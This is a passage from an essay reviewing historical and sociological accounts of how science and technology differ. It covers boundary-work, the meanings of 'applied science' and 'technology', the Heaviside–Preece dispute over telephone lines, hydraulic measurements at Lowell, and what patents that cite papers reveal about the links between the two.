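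The survey also suggests that the difference in values arises early. Among scientists who had finished their doctorates within the previous three years, 74 percent at universities considered independence very important, compared with 60 percent at companies. For salary the figures were 38 and 54 percent. These recent graduates would want much the same things if employers gradually taught scientists what to want. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found a similar split among doctoral students. Those who preferred industry already cared more about salary and less about the things that academic science offers. People evidently choose employers partly to suit their values.

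The evidence that employers change those values afterwards is weaker. University scientists who had graduated longer ago cared more about independence, which is consistent with universities encouraging that preference. But company scientists who had graduated longer ago cared less about money, the opposite of what one would expect if companies taught them to want it. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't separate the effects of age from differences between generations.

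### What happens when a researcher moves

Layton would classify some people differently from the economists Dasgupta and David. The economists would call a professor of mechanical engineering who publishes everything a scientist, and a chemist in a company's secret laboratory a technologist. Layton would classify each by what people in their community admire.

The two accounts also lead us to expect different things when people change employers. Suppose an engineer leaves a turbine company for a university and a physicist makes the opposite move. If the difference between the communities comes from the rules, the engineer should soon start publishing and the physicist should soon stop. If it comes from values acquired through training and long membership of a community, their behaviour should change less.

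None of these surveys followed the same people before and after they moved, which would be the ideal test. Lee and Miozzo come a little closer. They found that doctoral projects involving industrial research yield fewer papers, and since these students are still at a university, the setting of the project seems to matter. But students who care less about papers may also be more likely to choose such projects. Contact with industry also doesn't always discourage publishing, since the academics who publish the most are the most likely to collaborate with companies.

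Another approach is to look at cases where the rules changed and the people stayed where they were. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act allowed American universities to patent the results of publicly funded research. Barba Navaretti and colleagues regard it as a probable main cause of the growth in university patenting between 1965 and 1988. But fifteen of those years came before the Act, and Mody observes that academic patenting was already growing in the later 1960s, which suggests that the law sped up an existing trend. American engineering schools better support the economists' explanation. Their professors moved toward general theory when research grants became an important source of money, though they were still training engineers.

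The evidence so far suggests that rules explain what researchers do with their results, and that values explain where they choose to work. The economists' account also relies on values. Open science can't offer its members a share of the profits, so Barba Navaretti and colleagues say that it has to teach students to crave recognition and look down on money. Students who learn these values won't lose them as soon as they join a company. Bardeen and Brattain kept the transistor secret for seven months, as their employer's rules required, but they still wanted their paper in the *Physical Review*.

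Dasgupta and David were also writing about research, which most engineers don't do. A civil engineer who designs a road bridge earns a fee whether or not the design contains anything new, and she has no discovery to publish or hide. The rules of disclosure therefore explain little about her, but Layton's account, in which engineers most admire successful designers and builders, applies to her directly.

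## The case against a fixed boundary

Historians and economists have traced the difference between scientists and engineers to values, outputs, knowledge and reward rules, and each account puts the boundary in a different place. Sceptics suggest that there is no fixed boundary, though it may be that nobody has found the right criterion yet. Some sceptics argue that people drew the boundary to serve their own interests, others that the words for each side have changed meaning too often for it to be fixed, and others that it disappears when one watches researchers at work.

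### Tyndall's two boundaries

Philosophers have long looked for a property that all science has and nothing else does. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, set that search aside and asked how scientists draw the line in public and what they gain by it. He called this boundary-work, which means picking out certain characteristics of science to contrast it with some other activity. Scientists do this when they want authority, money or freedom from interference.

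Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, the physicist who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London. British scientists in the 1860s and 1870s had few paid posts and poor laboratories, and Tyndall used his public lectures to ask for more support. The clergy stood in his way because they had power over education and claimed authority over natural events. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid, for example, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall backed a proposal to have the country pray for the patients of one hospital and compare the death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment.

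Engineers were an obstacle because they had done so well without scientists. The writer Samuel Smiles observed in 1874 that most of the great English mechanics were self-educated men who had learned in the workshop. Taxpayers who believed this had little reason to pay for physics laboratories.

Tyndall described science differently depending on which rival he had in mind. The table condenses Gieryn's account.

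| | Compared with religion | Compared with mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Science improves material life, while religion offers comfort | Science is worth pursuing without any practical use, like reading the *Iliad* |
| Method | Scientists check their theories against observed facts | Scientists go beyond observed facts to the hidden causes |
| Motive | Scientists put aside emotion and prejudice | Scientists want knowledge, while mechanics want money |

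Brewing was one of his examples of a mechanical art. He said brewers had learned from long experience how to make good beer but could not explain why a batch went sour.

Gieryn connects these choices to the people Tyndall had to persuade. William Gladstone, who was prime minister for much of the period, often argued that industrialists would profit from useful research and could therefore pay for it themselves. If science was also a form of culture, the government had a reason to pay for it. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the political elite, were more likely to accept a subject that trained the mind than one that made money.

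Gieryn thinks science really is both theoretical and empirical, and both useful and worth pursuing for its own sake, so he does not accuse Tyndall of dishonesty. The two descriptions also conflict less than they seem to. A physicist can rely on observation more than a theologian does and still theorize more than a brewer. So Tyndall's changes of emphasis are better evidence that his interests determined which differences he mentioned, and they don't show that there was no real difference between physicists and mechanics.

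A more recent example in Gieryn's article directly concerns the boundary between science and technology. In 1982 American officials feared that the Soviet military was exploiting open American research, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at a meeting of optical engineers. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research produces knowledge of nature, not recipes for making hardware, and should stay free of controls. But the panel also told legislators that America's technological leadership depended on science, and that in many fields the distinction between basic and applied research was becoming less relevant. Gieryn points out that these claims are compatible, since basic knowledge can become useful later. But any knowledge that eventually helped American engineers would presumably help Soviet ones too.

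After studying more disputes of this kind, Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, concluded that no stable criteria absolutely separate science from non-science.

### What each side gained from "applied science"

The physicist Tyndall described engineers to his audience, but engineers did boundary-work too. The historian Ronald Kline (1995) found this in *Construing "Technology" as "Applied Science"*, a study of what American scientists and engineers said in public between 1880 and 1945. The philosopher Heather Douglas draws on his findings in *Pure Science and the Problem of Progress* for her history of the distinction between pure and applied science.

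Scientists and engineers meant different things by "applied science." The biologist Thomas Huxley said in 1880 that he often wished nobody had invented the phrase, because it suggested that useful knowledge was a separate kind of knowledge. Huxley and Rowland thought it could only mean applying the results of pure science to particular problems. That definition gave scientists a share of the credit for the telegraph and the electric light, and so a claim on public money.

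Robert Thurston and the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz described a kind of research that engineers did for themselves, using scientific methods more than established scientific theories. Steinmetz's best-known result is an example. Iron in an electrical machine wastes energy as heat each time its magnetism reverses. In the early 1890s Steinmetz found by measurement that this loss rises roughly as the 1.6th power of the peak magnetization, so doubling the magnetization about triples the loss. No theory of magnetism predicted the exponent, but designers could use it in their calculations. Engineers who did such work could claim to be more than craftsmen following rules of thumb, without becoming assistants to physicists.

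By the early twentieth century many engineers had adopted the scientists' meaning. In 1912 Gano Dunn, the president of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, called engineering "Science's handmaid" and said that the idea of utility has no place in science. According to Douglas, the change came about because few engineers did research and because scientists' standing had risen so far that engineers gained from the association. After the First World War, scientists employed in industry also praised pure science, because understanding it made them more than technicians.

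So engineers helped the applied-science view succeed, although Layton attacked it for putting them below scientists. They accepted a place below physicists partly because it put them above mechanics. Kline's evidence weakens the idea that each community consistently defended its own values. But Dunn insisted that engineering was not science. He was also speaking in public, and what a society's president says in an address may differ from what its members admire and reward in one another's work, such as the design of an efficient transformer.

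Some people rejected both rankings. Alexander Graham Bell put the person who makes a discovery and also builds the machine that uses it above anyone who does only one. In 1886 the physician John Shaw Billings said that scientists who boasted of pursuing knowledge for its own sake could please themselves but had no cause to be proud of it.

Rowland had used the distinction to ask for money, but later scientists used it to resist government control of research. In 1940 British scientists founded the Society for Freedom in Science to oppose colleagues who wanted the government to plan research around social needs. Its members wanted to protect pure science from this planning, so they insisted that it was fundamentally different from applied science. John Pearson, an industrial physicist, objected in *Science* in 1944 that what mattered was the quality of the investigator, and that universities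 and companies both had good and bad ones.

### Words that changed their meaning

These disputes spanned several generations, and the people in them did not always mean the same thing by the same words. Coleridge took his distinction between pure and applied sciences from Immanuel Kant. Pure sciences rested on reason alone and were necessarily true, while applied sciences also depended on experience and were less certain. By this standard, as Douglas observes, everything we now call science would be applied science, including Rowland's own physics experiments.

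The historian Robert Bud argues in *Categorizing Science in Nineteenth and Early Twentieth-Century Britain* that the Victorian idea of applied science combined three older ones. One was Coleridge's. Another was "science applied to the arts", translated from the name for a kind of teaching at a Paris technical institution. The third was "practical science", an older English phrase for empirical knowledge not necessarily derived from theory. When Jeremy Bentham helped translate a work on chemistry in 1783, he called the applied part "popular chemistry" because the phrase "applied chemistry" was not yet available to him.

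Campaigners used the phrase "applied science" to suit their aims. In the 1840s the chemist J. F. W. Johnston told British farmers that applied science, by which he largely meant techniques such as soil analysis, could save them when they lost their tariff on foreign wheat. In 1868 the ironmaster and member of Parliament Bernhard Samuelson wanted an inquiry into scientific teaching for industrial workers. He asked about "theoretical and applied science" rather than "technical education" because manufacturers might think the latter meant replacing training in the factory.

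Bud also studied about a thousand newspaper articles that used the phrase "applied science". Some writers meant machines as well as knowledge about them. Others meant the belief that science had produced Britain's industrial successes, or the hope that it would produce more. A journalist who praised applied science in 1870 may therefore have been praising locomotives without making any claim about where engineers got their ideas.

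Bud claims that applied science was the main category in British public debate, and that people defined pure science as what was left over. The chemist Alexander Williamson made a plea for pure science in 1870, thirteen years before Rowland's, because the public seemed to care only about applied science. As categories in public debate, the two seem to have developed in roughly the opposite order to the one in the applied-science view, where applied science follows from pure science.

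The word "technology" is equally unreliable. *Technik Comes to America* (2006), by the historian Eric Schatzberg, traces how its meaning changed. For most of the nineteenth century, English speakers used it for the study of the useful arts, rather than for tools and machines themselves. In 1855, for example, the University of Edinburgh appointed a professor of technology to teach about manufacturing. German engineers and social scientists used *Technik* for the practical arts as a whole, including the methods and equipment of industry. In the early twentieth century, the American economist Thorstein Veblen gave "technology" much of the meaning of *Technik*. This broader sense became common in English only over the next few decades.

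Historians can easily read later categories into earlier periods. Kaldewey and Schauz criticize the historian Daniel Kevles for defining the "abstract" and "practical" science of nineteenth-century Americans in terms that fit the later distinction between basic and applied research. The cultural historian Leo Marx (2010) notes the continuing popularity of histories in which *Homo sapiens* gained a unique power over nature through mechanical inventions. Calling a flint axe "technology" makes it look like an early step toward modern engineering.

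Even the sentence "technologists in 1800 learned little from scientists" uses two terms that nobody then used in the modern sense. The philosopher William Whewell coined "scientist" only in 1833. But historians often use terms that the people they study didn't know. They can measure inflation in the Roman Empire, for example, because prices rose whether or not Romans had a word for it. Communities are a harder case because their members have to recognize one another, partly by name. Still, a historian can use the names that people did have, and ask whether millwrights and natural philosophers in 1800 trained differently and admired different things. Bud's and Schatzberg's findings make it risky to trace two communities called science and technology back through the centuries. They weaken Layton's thesis about American engineers around 1900 less, because those engineers had societies and called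 themselves engineers.

### Technoscience

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought historians should not begin by sorting people into scientists and technologists. In *Science in Action* (1987), he recommended following researchers at work, before anyone knows whether they will succeed. He used the word "technoscience" for everything that goes into a result, including the money, equipment and allies that scientists usually leave out of their papers. He reserved the phrase "science and technology", in quotation marks, for what remains once people have settled who deserves the credit.

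Latour described the head of a laboratory who spends the week with drug companies, government officials and journal editors, while a colleague stays at the bench and thinks she is doing only science. She can work undisturbed only because the head is out finding money and people who want her results. An observer who followed only her would wrongly conclude that research has little to do with industry or politics. On Latour's account, the research that looks purest often depends on the most outside connections.

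Latour treats the question of who made Rudolf Diesel's engine work as separate from the later argument over who deserved credit for it. Diesel started from the theory of heat engines and hoped to burn fuel without raising its temperature, which in theory would waste very little heat. Engineers at a machine works in Augsburg spent about four years with him getting an engine to run well, and the one that worked in 1897 did not burn fuel that way. The engine looks like applied physics if Diesel's idea gets the credit, but like a workshop achievement if the credit goes to the engineers who solved the problems of pumps, valves and fuel injection.

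This warning is useful because Rowland and Bush both told the history of technology by crediting the first discoverer. But people can depend on one another completely and still belong to separate communities. A hospital's surgeons and accountants need each other, yet they train separately and earn respect for different things. The bench scientist and the head of the laboratory may differ in the same way. Latour's method of following a single project from person to person is good at finding connections but less suited to finding out whose approval each person wants.

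The term "technoscience" also has a history. Mody, who works in science and technology studies, the field that Latour helped to shape, calls it one of the field's favourite terms. He would like to see more research on how the field acquired its "sometimes ahistorical view" of what counts as science and technology. Imposing a modern lack of division on the eighteenth century could be as mistaken as imposing modern divisions.

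### Three places to look for the line

Douglas argues on philosophical grounds that no line can be drawn between pure and applied science, and considers three ways people have tried to draw one. The first is by location, with pure science in universities and applied science in companies. But academics do a great deal of applied research, especially since American law encouraged them to patent it, and industrial laboratories do some pure research.

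The content of the research doesn't provide a fixed boundary either. Attempts to apply a theory have led to theoretical breakthroughs, and theoretical work has suggested new applications. Researchers applying a theory can seldom just look up the answer, and they may end up changing the theory.

That leaves intention, the criterion most defenders of the distinction use. Stokes, for example, thought basic research differs from applied research because its aim is to widen understanding. Douglas replies that applied researchers have this aim too. She also objects that scientists have used their intentions to avoid responsibility. A biologist who wanted only to understand a virus is still partly responsible if others can foreseeably use the results to make a weapon.

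The argument about responsibility seems right, but it doesn't show that intentions can't distinguish two kinds of research. A driver who didn't mean to hit anyone may still be to blame, but we can still tell an accident from an attack. Her reply to Stokes is stronger, although it mainly shows that most research has mixed aims. Researchers still have to decide when to stop, and that depends on what they are trying to achieve. Once a turbine blade survives its tests, someone who wants a better blade can stop, even if nobody knows why it survived, while someone who wants to know why metals crack has to carry on.

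Douglas thinks giving up the distinction would also solve a problem about scientific progress. When scientists replace one theory with another, they sometimes lose explanations. Chemists before Antoine Lavoisier had an explanation for why metals are shiny and can be hammered into shape, but after his revolution in the eighteenth century, chemists set the question aside. If science is mainly theory, it is hard to call this progress. But people very rarely lose an ability to predict or control something, so Douglas proposes measuring scientific progress by the growth of those abilities. By this measure, astronomers make progress when their predictions improve, even though they can't control the stars. She accepts that a new way of killing people would also count, and concludes that society has to judge which kinds of progress it wants.

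This brings scientists' achievements much closer to engineers', and it resembles Pitt's test of whether people can act on a claim successfully. But Douglas is discussing two kinds of research, and an engineer who designs an ordinary road bridge may do no research at all. Her argument therefore leaves open whether that engineer belongs to the same community as a physicist. In her account, the distinction between the two kinds of research also shaped government funding, the curriculum and even the philosophy of science for most of a century.

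### What an argued boundary can do

A boundary can have such effects no matter how people came to draw it. Gieryn himself begins by noting that while philosophers argue about how to define science, schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, funding agencies support physicists but not psychics, and journal editors reject papers as unscientific.

His study of phrenology shows that people who lose such an argument can be shut out of institutions. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull, and in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh many people regarded their leader, George Combe, as a scientist. The city's anatomists argued that phrenology was too vague to test and that phrenologists had religious aims. Combe replied that anyone could check his claims by observation. The anatomists won, and Combe failed to get the chair of logic at the university. The Edinburgh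 School of Arts refused to let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a section.

Engineers also face boundaries of this kind. American states require a licensed engineer to approve the plans for a public bridge, and a physicist who did the same calculations could not sign them. Legislators and professional societies created this rule, and they could change it. Until they do, it gives people who want to build bridges a reason to take engineering degrees and to care what other engineers think of them. Boundary-work can therefore help produce communities like the ones Layton described.

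This explanation may also account for the differences between countries better than Layton's. If engineers emphasize whatever will win them posts and respect, French engineers had good reason to praise mathematics, and German engineers to insist that technical science was more than applied science.

Layton returned to his metaphor in a 1987 response, *Through the Looking Glass*. He had conceded ten years earlier that science and technology are much alike, but he could still hold that scientists and engineers form two communities. Latour and Douglas mostly show that the two groups do similar things, while Layton's claim was about what they respect. The sceptics' evidence weakens that claim less than it weakens his explanation that the opposite rankings follow from the nature of knowing and doing.

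Historians also had their own boundary to defend. Invention & Technology reports that many historians of science once regarded technology as "tinkering", unworthy of serious study. Many historians of technology thought their rivals wrote endlessly about Copernicus and ignored the engines and smelters that changed the world. Each side described the other's subject in a way that flattered its own, much as Tyndall did.

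### Forman's reversal

Paul Forman argued that science lost its cultural primacy to technology around 1980, which assumes that the two can be told apart. In *The History of Knowledge Approach and the Difference between Science and Technology*, the historian David Gugerli quotes Forman's phrase for this change, the "postmodern reversal of primacy between science and technology", and describes it as also a shift from theory to practice. Forman accused historians of technology of choosing to leave science out of their histories, and according to Gugerli, leading members of the field reacted harshly.

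Several events support Forman's date. In 1980 the biotechnology company Genentech first sold shares to the public, Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act, and the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism. Mody found a similar break in *Historical Studies in the Physical Sciences*, a journal that had published some of Forman's best-known work. Its first eleven volumes, from 1969 to 1980, dealt almost entirely with academic physics. The twelfth, which began in 1981, had several articles on bombs, electrical technology and industrial research, including one on the transistor.

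Mody explains the journal's change differently. Many of its later authors trained or worked in science and technology studies, where they learned to look for connections between science and the rest of society. Most of their articles are about science before 1980, and they find the connections there too. Mody suspects that Forman would reply that historians who live after 1980 cannot help reading their own world into the past. Bud and Schatzberg give the same warning, but Forman would be using it to defend the boundary.

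Forman's thesis is a weaker answer to Gieryn than to Latour. It requires only that people distinguished science from technology and valued them differently, which Gieryn would readily accept. It doesn't require the two to differ independently of what people thought. A change in public esteem also wouldn't necessarily change what scientists and engineers admire among themselves. A physicist who left a university to found a company in 1985 might have impressed the public while former colleagues still admired theorists more.

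## How knowledge and people cross between the two

Physicists and engineers can use each other's work even if physicists admire theorists and engineers admire designers. Accounts of the division disagree about how and how often this happens. On the applied-science view, engineers pick up new findings as scientists make them. Price thought engineers mostly used the science they had learned at school, and Layton thought they reworked whatever they borrowed. On Allen's account, new results would reach engineers sooner than on Price's, but only through a few well-read "gatekeepers". It is also unclear what heavy borrowing would show about the division. Latour took it as a reason not to assume two groups from the start, while Layton's view is compatible with it as long as each community judges what it borrows by its own standards.

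### The quarrel over telephone lines

In the late 1880s, British electrical experts argued over how signals travel along wires. *Practice vs. Theory* (Hunt, 1983) dates the debate to 1888–1891, though the dispute began a little earlier. William Preece, who headed the Post Office's telegraph engineers, argued for relying on practical experience. His opponents were Oliver Lodge, a physicist in Liverpool, and Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who had left school at sixteen and now worked on electrical theory at his parents' home. Both belonged to the small group that *The Maxwellians* (Hunt, 1991) credits with turning James Clerk Maxwell's difficult theory of electricity and magnetism into the one physicists use today.

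Preece based his rule for how far a telephone line could carry speech on a theory of undersea telegraph cables that the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had published in 1855. Thomson considered a cable's resistance, which is how strongly it opposes a current, and its capacitance, which is how much charge it stores for each volt. In his theory, a signal spreads along the cable much as heat spreads along a metal bar, so a sharp pulse arrives as a slow swell. Preece concluded that a line's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance limits how far speech can travel.

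If a cable has a resistance of 50 ohms and a capacitance of 0.05 microfarads per kilometre, 20 kilometres of it has 1,000 ohms and 1 microfarad, so the product is 1,000. Over 40 kilometres both totals double and the product is 4,000. By Preece's rule, an engineer who wanted to double the range would need wire with a quarter of the resistance per kilometre, which means a lot more copper. TheArticle's *A battle of now forgotten 19th physicists brought the world TV* notes that practical experience also seemed to show a limit.

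Heaviside added two more properties. Inductance is a current's tendency to keep flowing because of the magnetic field around it, rather like the inertia of a moving body. Leakage conductance measures how easily current escapes through the insulation. With all four quantities taken per kilometre, Heaviside's condition for a signal to keep its shape is

R/L = G/C

where R is resistance, L inductance, G leakage conductance and C capacitance.

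The condition makes sense if one thinks of the signal as a wave that carries energy in both a magnetic and an electric field. Resistance drains the magnetic energy at a rate that depends on R/L, and leakage drains the electric energy at a rate that depends on G/C. Unless the two rates are equal, high and low tones fade by different amounts and travel at different speeds, which blurs speech. With equal rates, the voice arrives fainter but undistorted.

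Suppose the cable above has an inductance of 0.0006 henries and a leakage conductance of one millionth of a siemens per kilometre. Then R/L is about 83,000 per second and G/C is 20 per second, so the cable is far from meeting the condition. An engineer could meet it by making the insulation about 4,000 times leakier, but then only 1 percent of the signal would remain after the first ten kilometres. Raising the inductance to 2.5 henries per kilometre would also work, but it is impractical too. A much smaller increase is enough. The table shows how much of a tone's strength remains after 20 kilometres if the engineer raises the inductance to only 0.05 henries per kilometre, ignoring the resistance of the added coils.

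| | Low tone (300 cycles per second) | High tone (3,000 cycles per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Cable as laid | 38% | 6% |
| Cable with added inductance | 61% | 60% |

By Preece's rule, the coils could only do harm, because they add resistance and the rule takes no account of inductance.

Preece also had evidence for his view, since engineers knew that a single coil of high inductance ruined the speech on a line. According to *Oliver Heaviside* (Hunt, 2012), Preece called self-induction a "bête noire" and used it to justify replacing iron wires with copper ones, at great expense. Copper was the better metal, but largely because its resistance is lower. So his practice was sound but his explanation was poor, as with Bunge's telescope makers. Heaviside proposed many coils at regular intervals. He compared them to birdshot spread along a clothesline, whose weight helps the line carry waves, whereas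 a single heavy lump would reflect much of the wave.

The idea began in 1886, when Heaviside's brother Arthur, a Post Office engineer, found that connecting more telephones across a line made speech clearer. Oliver worked out that each telephone let some current leak away, which reduced the distortion but weakened the signal. The brothers wrote a joint paper that also recommended adding inductance. As an employee, Arthur needed permission to publish it, and in April 1887 Preece declared it worthless and blocked it. Arthur gave way, while Oliver, who had no employer, spent the summer writing abusive letters about Preece to a trade journal. Dasgupta and David's rules of disclosure explain much of the difference between the brothers' responses, though Oliver's temper must explain some of it.

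### How the theory reached the engineers

Preece's rule was itself a piece of physics, thirty years old and designed for slow telegraph signals on long cables, and Heaviside had learned about cables by working on one. Their quarrel therefore looks less like one between engineers and scientists than one between science that engineers had already absorbed and science that they had not, which is close to what Price would expect.

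Price also seems right that print alone carried little knowledge between scientists and engineers. From 1882 Heaviside wrote regularly for the *Electrician*, a weekly owned by cable interests and bought by working engineers. A new editor cancelled the series in 1887, saying he had asked around and found nobody who read it. Few engineers could follow the mathematical notation Heaviside used.

Heaviside's theory got little notice until Lodge, a physicist with a public platform, took it up. In March 1888 Lodge lectured on lightning protection. Engineers generally wanted a conductor of low resistance to take lightning to earth. Lodge discharged a Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores charge, into a long wire and found that the current surged back and forth. Inductance hinders such rapid surges far more than it hinders a steady current, so low resistance did not guarantee safety. While looking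 for a theory of the surges, Lodge found Heaviside's articles in a physics journal, and he praised them in his second lecture. That September he debated lightning with Preece at the British Association's meeting in Bath, where physicists were also celebrating Heinrich Hertz's detection of electromagnetic waves in air. In January 1889 Thomson, whose old theory lay behind Preece's rule, praised Heaviside's theory in his presidential address to the Institution of Electrical Engineers.

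The theory had won respect, but loaded telephone lines were not yet for sale. Hunt recounts that the physicist Michael Pupin patented inductive loading in 1899 and sold the rights to AT&T, the American telephone company, for $500,000. George Campbell, who worked for AT&T and had studied mathematical physics, independently worked out how closely the loading coils must be spaced. If they are too far apart, they act as separate lumps and the line blocks the higher tones. Heaviside had not patented the idea, and he earned nothing from it.

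Pupin's patent came twelve years after the blocked paper, about as long as a discovery might take to pass through the classroom in Price's model. Both Pupin and Campbell had learned the new electrical theory as advanced students, so education did matter. But they also had to work out the spacing of the coils, a new theoretical problem that arose only because someone wanted to build the line.

Knowledge also went the other way. Heaviside took up Maxwell's theory in the 1870s because he needed tools for the problems of cable telegraphy, according to AIP's *The Victorian Cable Empire and the Making of Maxwell's Equations* (2023). He thought of telegraphy as sending energy along a wire without distortion, but Maxwell's theory did not yet show how energy moves from place to place. Working this out led him to replace Maxwell's twenty equations with the four now taught as Maxwell's equations. According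 to Inference's *Agents in the Ether*, a review of Hunt's later work, Hunt argues that technology pushes science along as often as science pulls technology. The telegraph case is good evidence that technology can push science along, but a few cases can't establish that it does so as often as the reverse.

Heaviside's standards of proof were closer to an engineer's than to a mathematician's. In the 1890s he solved differential equations by treating differentiation as if it were an ordinary number. The Royal Society rejected one of his papers on the method because he handled infinite series too freely. He asked whether he should refuse his dinner because he did not fully understand digestion. Engineers later adopted the method widely, and Paul Dirac, who trained as an electrical engineer before becoming a theoretical physicist, learned it as a student. One community can therefore adopt a technique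 long before the other accepts it.

### Measuring water at Lowell

Engineers eventually adopted a theory in the telephone case, but with the hydraulic turbine, which Layton studied after *Technology as Knowledge*, they adopted methods and used them to get their own results. In *From Rule-of-Thumb to Scientific Engineering*, Layton wrote about James B. Francis, a British-born engineer in Lowell, Massachusetts, where the textile mills ran on water power. Layton credits Francis with helping to move American engineering from a craft to a scientific basis and with tying it firmly to experiment.

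The mills had a fixed supply of falling water, so their power depended on how efficiently they used it. The older breastwheels, turned by the weight of water in buckets on the rim, delivered at most 65 percent of the water's power to the machinery. The National Park Service's *Water Power in the Mills* reports that the turbines Uriah Boyden and Francis tested delivered up to 88 percent, or about a third more power from the same river.

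An engineer finds the efficiency of a turbine by dividing the power at the shaft by the power in the falling water, which requires knowing how much water goes through. One way to measure this is to run the water over a weir, a low dam with a level edge, and measure its depth there. A simple theory, which treats each layer of water as if it had fallen freely, gives a flow of 5.35bh^1.5 cubic feet per second, where b is the width of the weir and h is the depth of water above its edge, both in feet. Francis's experiments gave 3.33bh^1.5 for a weir as wide as its channel. The exponent matched the theory, but the coefficient was much smaller, mainly because the stream narrows as it passes over the edge.

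For a weir ten feet wide with water one foot deep, the theory gives 53.5 cubic feet per second and Francis's formula gives 33.3. An engineer who trusted the theory would overestimate the water reaching the turbine and rate an 88 percent efficient turbine at only 55 percent. The form of the equation came from mechanics, but the designer also needed the measured coefficient. *The Lowell Hydraulic Experiments*, published in 1855, brought Francis international acclaim. His decision to publish hardly fits Price's description of technologists as people who keep quiet about their work. But Francis's employer supplied water to the mills, and a company that sold turbines might have been less willing to let him publish.

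Engineers were doing their own experiments by the eighteenth century, so it is misleading to describe them as "adopting scientific methods" from physicists. According to the Society for the History of Technology's memoir of Layton, he found that American and European millwrights had more of their own design traditions and research methods from that century onward than he had expected. The English engineer John Smeaton, for instance, tested model water wheels in the 1750s by changing one factor at a time. He presented the results to the Royal Society, so his experiments were part of both engineering and science from the start.

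The methods did not stay in use, either. McCoy's *Evolution of Hydraulic Prime Movers* describes a "cut and try" period from 1860 to a little after 1900, when American makers generally relied on the pattern maker's judgement rather than mathematical analysis to shape the wheel. This fits poorly with any account in which engineering steadily becomes more scientific. It is easier to reconcile with Layton's claim that engineers chose for themselves what to take, since the makers evidently decided they could do without the calculations.

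### Patents that cite papers

Case histories can't show what usually happens, as Price complained. Two studies of where innovations came from, commissioned by American government bodies in the 1960s, had the same problem. *Linking science to technology* (Hammarfelt, 2021) describes how the Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined the development of twenty weapon systems and traced about a tenth of the critical events to research, and hardly any to basic research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, responded with a study called TRACES. It examined five innovations, including the videotape recorder and oral contraceptives, and found strong links to basic science in all of them. Both studies produced results that suited their sponsors, and the results depended on which cases the investigators had picked.

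Francis Narin, who had worked on TRACES, turned to patents because they offered a large body of evidence that nobody had selected to make a point. A patent lists earlier documents, which sometimes include scientific papers. In *Is technology becoming science?*, Narin and Noma (1985) found that recent biotechnology patents and bioscience papers cited work of similar age. In biotechnology, at least, inventors were following the newest science about as closely as scientists were, although Price thought that patents lacked a research front.

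Price compared science and technology to a pair of dancers who keep the same rhythm but rarely touch. Narin and Noma adapted his image to describe partners in so close an embrace that one could hardly separate them. They still thought basic research led the dance, and warned that cutting its funding could hurt technology. As Hammarfelt recounts, Martin Meyer objected that the closer the partners get, the harder it is to tell who is leading. References of similar age are good evidence that inventors kept up with science, but they don't show whether science or technology led.

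Biotechnology was also a favourable case for knowledge passing from science to technology. In remarks published by the National Academies, a speaker reported that citations from patents to papers had risen 200 percent in six years, while the number of patents grew 25 to 30 percent. The links depended strongly on the subject. Biotechnology patents, for example, mainly cited clinical medicine and biomedical research.

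Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones made the first large comparison across fields in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They measured distance in citations, so a patent that cites a paper is one step from science, a patent that cites that patent but no paper is two steps away, and so on. They measured the distance from papers to patents in the same way. *Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes their finding that 61 percent of patents led back to a research article and 80 percent of articles cited at least once led forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. Molecular biology patents were close to science, while patents on chairs were far from it. Papers in nanotechnology were close to patents, and papers in mathematics were much further away.

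These shares are too high for Price's model of two fronts that touch only in exceptional cases. But a chain of citations gets weaker as it gets longer. If a patent for a hinge cites a patent for a coating, which cites a paper on polymers, the designer of the hinge may have learned nothing from the paper. Over several steps, a well-connected network will link many documents that have little to do with one another. Direct citations are a better test. In *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting*, Sam Arts and Nicola Melluso examined 7.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2023 and found that only 22 percent cited a paper. They take this as a sign that citations miss a lot, but it could also mean that much technology has no direct contact with the research front.

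In the newest of these distance studies, *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, Esposito (2026) followed citations forward from papers that acknowledged National Science Foundation funding until they reached a patent. He found a path for 360,419 papers, while another 194,452 had not reached a patent by 2021. The median path had three steps, in which one paper cited the original, another cited that paper, and a patent cited the last. On average this took eight years.

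Esposito's result falls between the rival accounts. Eight years is too short for Price's route through the classroom. But other scientists usually built on a finding before any inventor cited it, which fits Price's view that new science comes from recent science. Esposito looked only at the shortest path from each paper, so the typical path may well have been longer.

### What a patent citation does not prove

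References in a patent serve a legal purpose. The applicant has to show that the invention is new, and a patent examiner may add references that limit what the applicant can claim. Hammarfelt cites Arie Rip's comparison of these references to fences, which applicants put up around an invention to separate it from earlier work. An inventor may cite a paper to show that the invention doesn't derive from it, rather than to credit it as scientists often do.

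Inventors' own reports suggest that patent citations omit some research that inventors relied on and include papers that mattered little. In surveys that Arts and Melluso review, 30 to 65 percent of the patents whose inventors said they had relied on research cited no papers. Inventors also judged about 50 to 70 percent of the papers that patents did cite to be unimportant to the invention. A single citation is therefore about as likely to mislead as to inform, but a large difference in citations between biotechnology and furniture is probably real despite errors of this size.

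National law adds another distortion. American applicants have a "duty of candor" to disclose all the relevant earlier work they know of, and may lose the patent if they don't. This encourages them to cite too much. Rose, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning*, used a language model to compare the texts of patents and papers. Of 15.9 million citations, only 13 percent pointed to one of the thousand papers most similar to the patent. Citations in American patents were 7 percentage points less likely to do so than those in European patents on comparable subjects. A dissimilar paper can still be useful, for example when an inventor borrows a measuring technique from a distant field, but the low share is a reason not to treat the average citation as a close intellectual connection.

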